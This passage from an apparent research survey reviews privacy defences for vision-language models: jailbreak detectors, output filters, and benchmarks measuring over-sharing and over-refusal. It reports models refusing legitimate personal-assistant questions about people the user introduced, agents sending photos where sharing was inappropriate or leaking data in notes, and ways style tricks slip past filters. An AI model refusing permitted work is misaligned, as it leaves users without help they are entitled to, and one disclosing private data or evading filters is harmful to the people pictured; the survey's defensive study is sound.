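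None of these tests included a jailbreak. The refusal part relies on the state of the model at the end of a short, plain question, and a long persona or a set of worked examples could change that state considerably. Changes aimed at descriptions might resist jailbreaks better, since they don't depend on a refusal. The method also doesn't target names or addresses. The altered faces were much less similar to the originals than faces with random noise were, as measured by a face-recognition network (0.50 against 0.75, where 1 is identical), but the researchers didn't test whether a VLM could still name the person.

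### Detectors and filters

A detector is meant to recognise an attack before the model answers, but one trained on known jailbreaks may miss new ones. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector without any jailbreak examples.

Their method first trains a simple classifier at each layer of the VLM on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, all in plain form. Each classifier estimates how likely it is that the model regards an input as unsafe, and together the estimates form a profile $S$ of the input. A small network then learns to compress and rebuild the profiles of harmless inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar profiles poorly, so the detector flags an input when the error is above a threshold $\tau$:

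$$\lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert^2 > \tau$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the rebuilt profile. On average, the profiles of jailbreaks lay between those of harmless and plainly harmful requests. This fits the finding that a model can register harm internally and answer anyway.

The researchers tested the detector on five attacks it had never seen, three that manipulate text or images and two that alter pixels. Detection was almost perfect on LLaVA 1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every attack. When the researchers took the harmless questions from a different benchmark, the lowest score was 0.89, although the average for each model stayed above 0.96. The detector may therefore respond partly to how unusual an input looks. Its harmless training examples were simple questions about pictures, and a harder but harmless question can look unusual.

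Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million questions about images a day, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 1% of the harmless questions would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, or about 99% of all its alarms.

For personal data, the choice of training examples matters more. The classifiers were trained to recognise "unsafe" inputs from requests for harmful instructions, so "When is her birthday?" may look harmless at every layer. Liang and colleagues didn't test such questions, and their five attacks don't correspond to the typed versions of the six families. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer or someone running an open model can use it.

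Developers also build separate classifiers that check requests or answers, such as Qwen3Guard, which *PII-VisBench* used to judge disclosures. A classifier that reads only the answer has an advantage against several attack families, because an address still appears in the answer whether the attacker used a persona, a required opening, a set of examples or a split question. Style constraints can still hide a disclosure, because a filter that looks for ten digits will miss a phone number written out in words.

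A model's answer alone doesn't show whose address it contains. A filter that blocks every address will stop a disclosure about a stranger, but it will also block a user's own letter and an address that the model invented. For an agent, the filter has to check notes and emails as well as the visible reply, since most of the leaks that Wang and colleagues found did not appear in the reply.

### When the model refuses too much

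All of these defences can make a model less helpful, and models already decline some seemingly reasonable requests. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 VLMs as personal assistants. The user introduces a person with a few photographs or a description, then asks whether that person appears in a new picture, what they are wearing, or what they would enjoy there. The models don't have to identify a stranger, because the user has supplied all the information required.

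The most evasive model still declined or dodged 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people, about 30%. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet did this, but the Gemini models did not. When the question came straight after the introduction, the commercial models on average recognised animals and objects better than the open models did but recognised people worse, which suggests that caution, and not just weak vision, limited their recognition of people. After ten turns of unrelated conversation they did worse on all three, so caution can't be the whole explanation. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

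Some of this caution is defensible, because the same ability could help a stalker find someone in a large collection of photographs. Most of the test portraits came from films, so the models may also have refused because they recognised an actor. A refusal is harder to defend when the user has just listed a person's tastes and asks which activity in a picture that person would enjoy.

A safe partial answer, such as the neutral descriptions in Safe-LLaVA's training data, can be more useful than a flat refusal. The *MMPB* study found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 described what was visible more often than version 3.5, which tended to refuse outright. A description still doesn't tell a user whether the person pictured is their brother. Partial answers could also make prefix injection less effective, though none of these studies tested this. For example, the reply "Of course! The picture shows someone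 in a green coat outside a bakery" opens with agreement, as the attack instructs, but reveals nothing private.

#### Pairing appropriate and inappropriate sharing

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses each image twice to test for both excessive sharing and excessive refusal. In one example, a photographer sends a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archive. In the paired case, the same picture goes to an employer screening the person for a job. The benchmark has 1,026 such pairs, and the models act as agents that can send messages and attach files.

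Most of the 11 models shared the picture whether or not it was appropriate. GPT-4o shared it 98% of the time when it was appropriate and 90% when it wasn't. GPT-5 distinguished the two cases best, sharing it 92% of the time when it was appropriate and 57% when it wasn't. The models often judged appropriateness correctly when asked directly. GPT-4o, for example, was right about the sharing in these agent tasks 89% of the time.

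The researchers then tried four extra instructions on two models. The table shows how often the agent shared the picture.

| Model | Instruction | When inappropriate | When appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 3 | None | 82.1% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Check privacy norms first | 29.6% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Inspect the image first | 62.9% | 90.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Use a set refusal format | 63.5% | 93.3% |
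| Mistral Large 3 | Reason step by step first | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Check privacy norms first | 13.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Inspect the image first | 76.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Use a set refusal format | 54.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Reason step by step first | 69.1% | 91.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning prevented the most inappropriate disclosures by Mistral Large 3, but it also made the agent stop sharing almost everything, including information it should have shared. Asking the model to check who is sending what to whom, and whether the norms of the situation allow it, prevented most of the inappropriate disclosures and lowered the rate of appropriate ones by 2 to 5 percentage points.

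GPT-4o both wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the exact rates depend on what it labelled appropriate. In a check of 50 stories, the majority of human raters agreed with its labels 92% of the time.

The agents in this test received ordinary tasks without jailbreaks. An instruction to check privacy norms is only text in the prompt, so a jailbreak that assigns a persona or demands a particular opening to the reply would compete with it, as it does with safety training. Testing the same pairs with jailbreaks would show whether the check still distinguishes the two cases.
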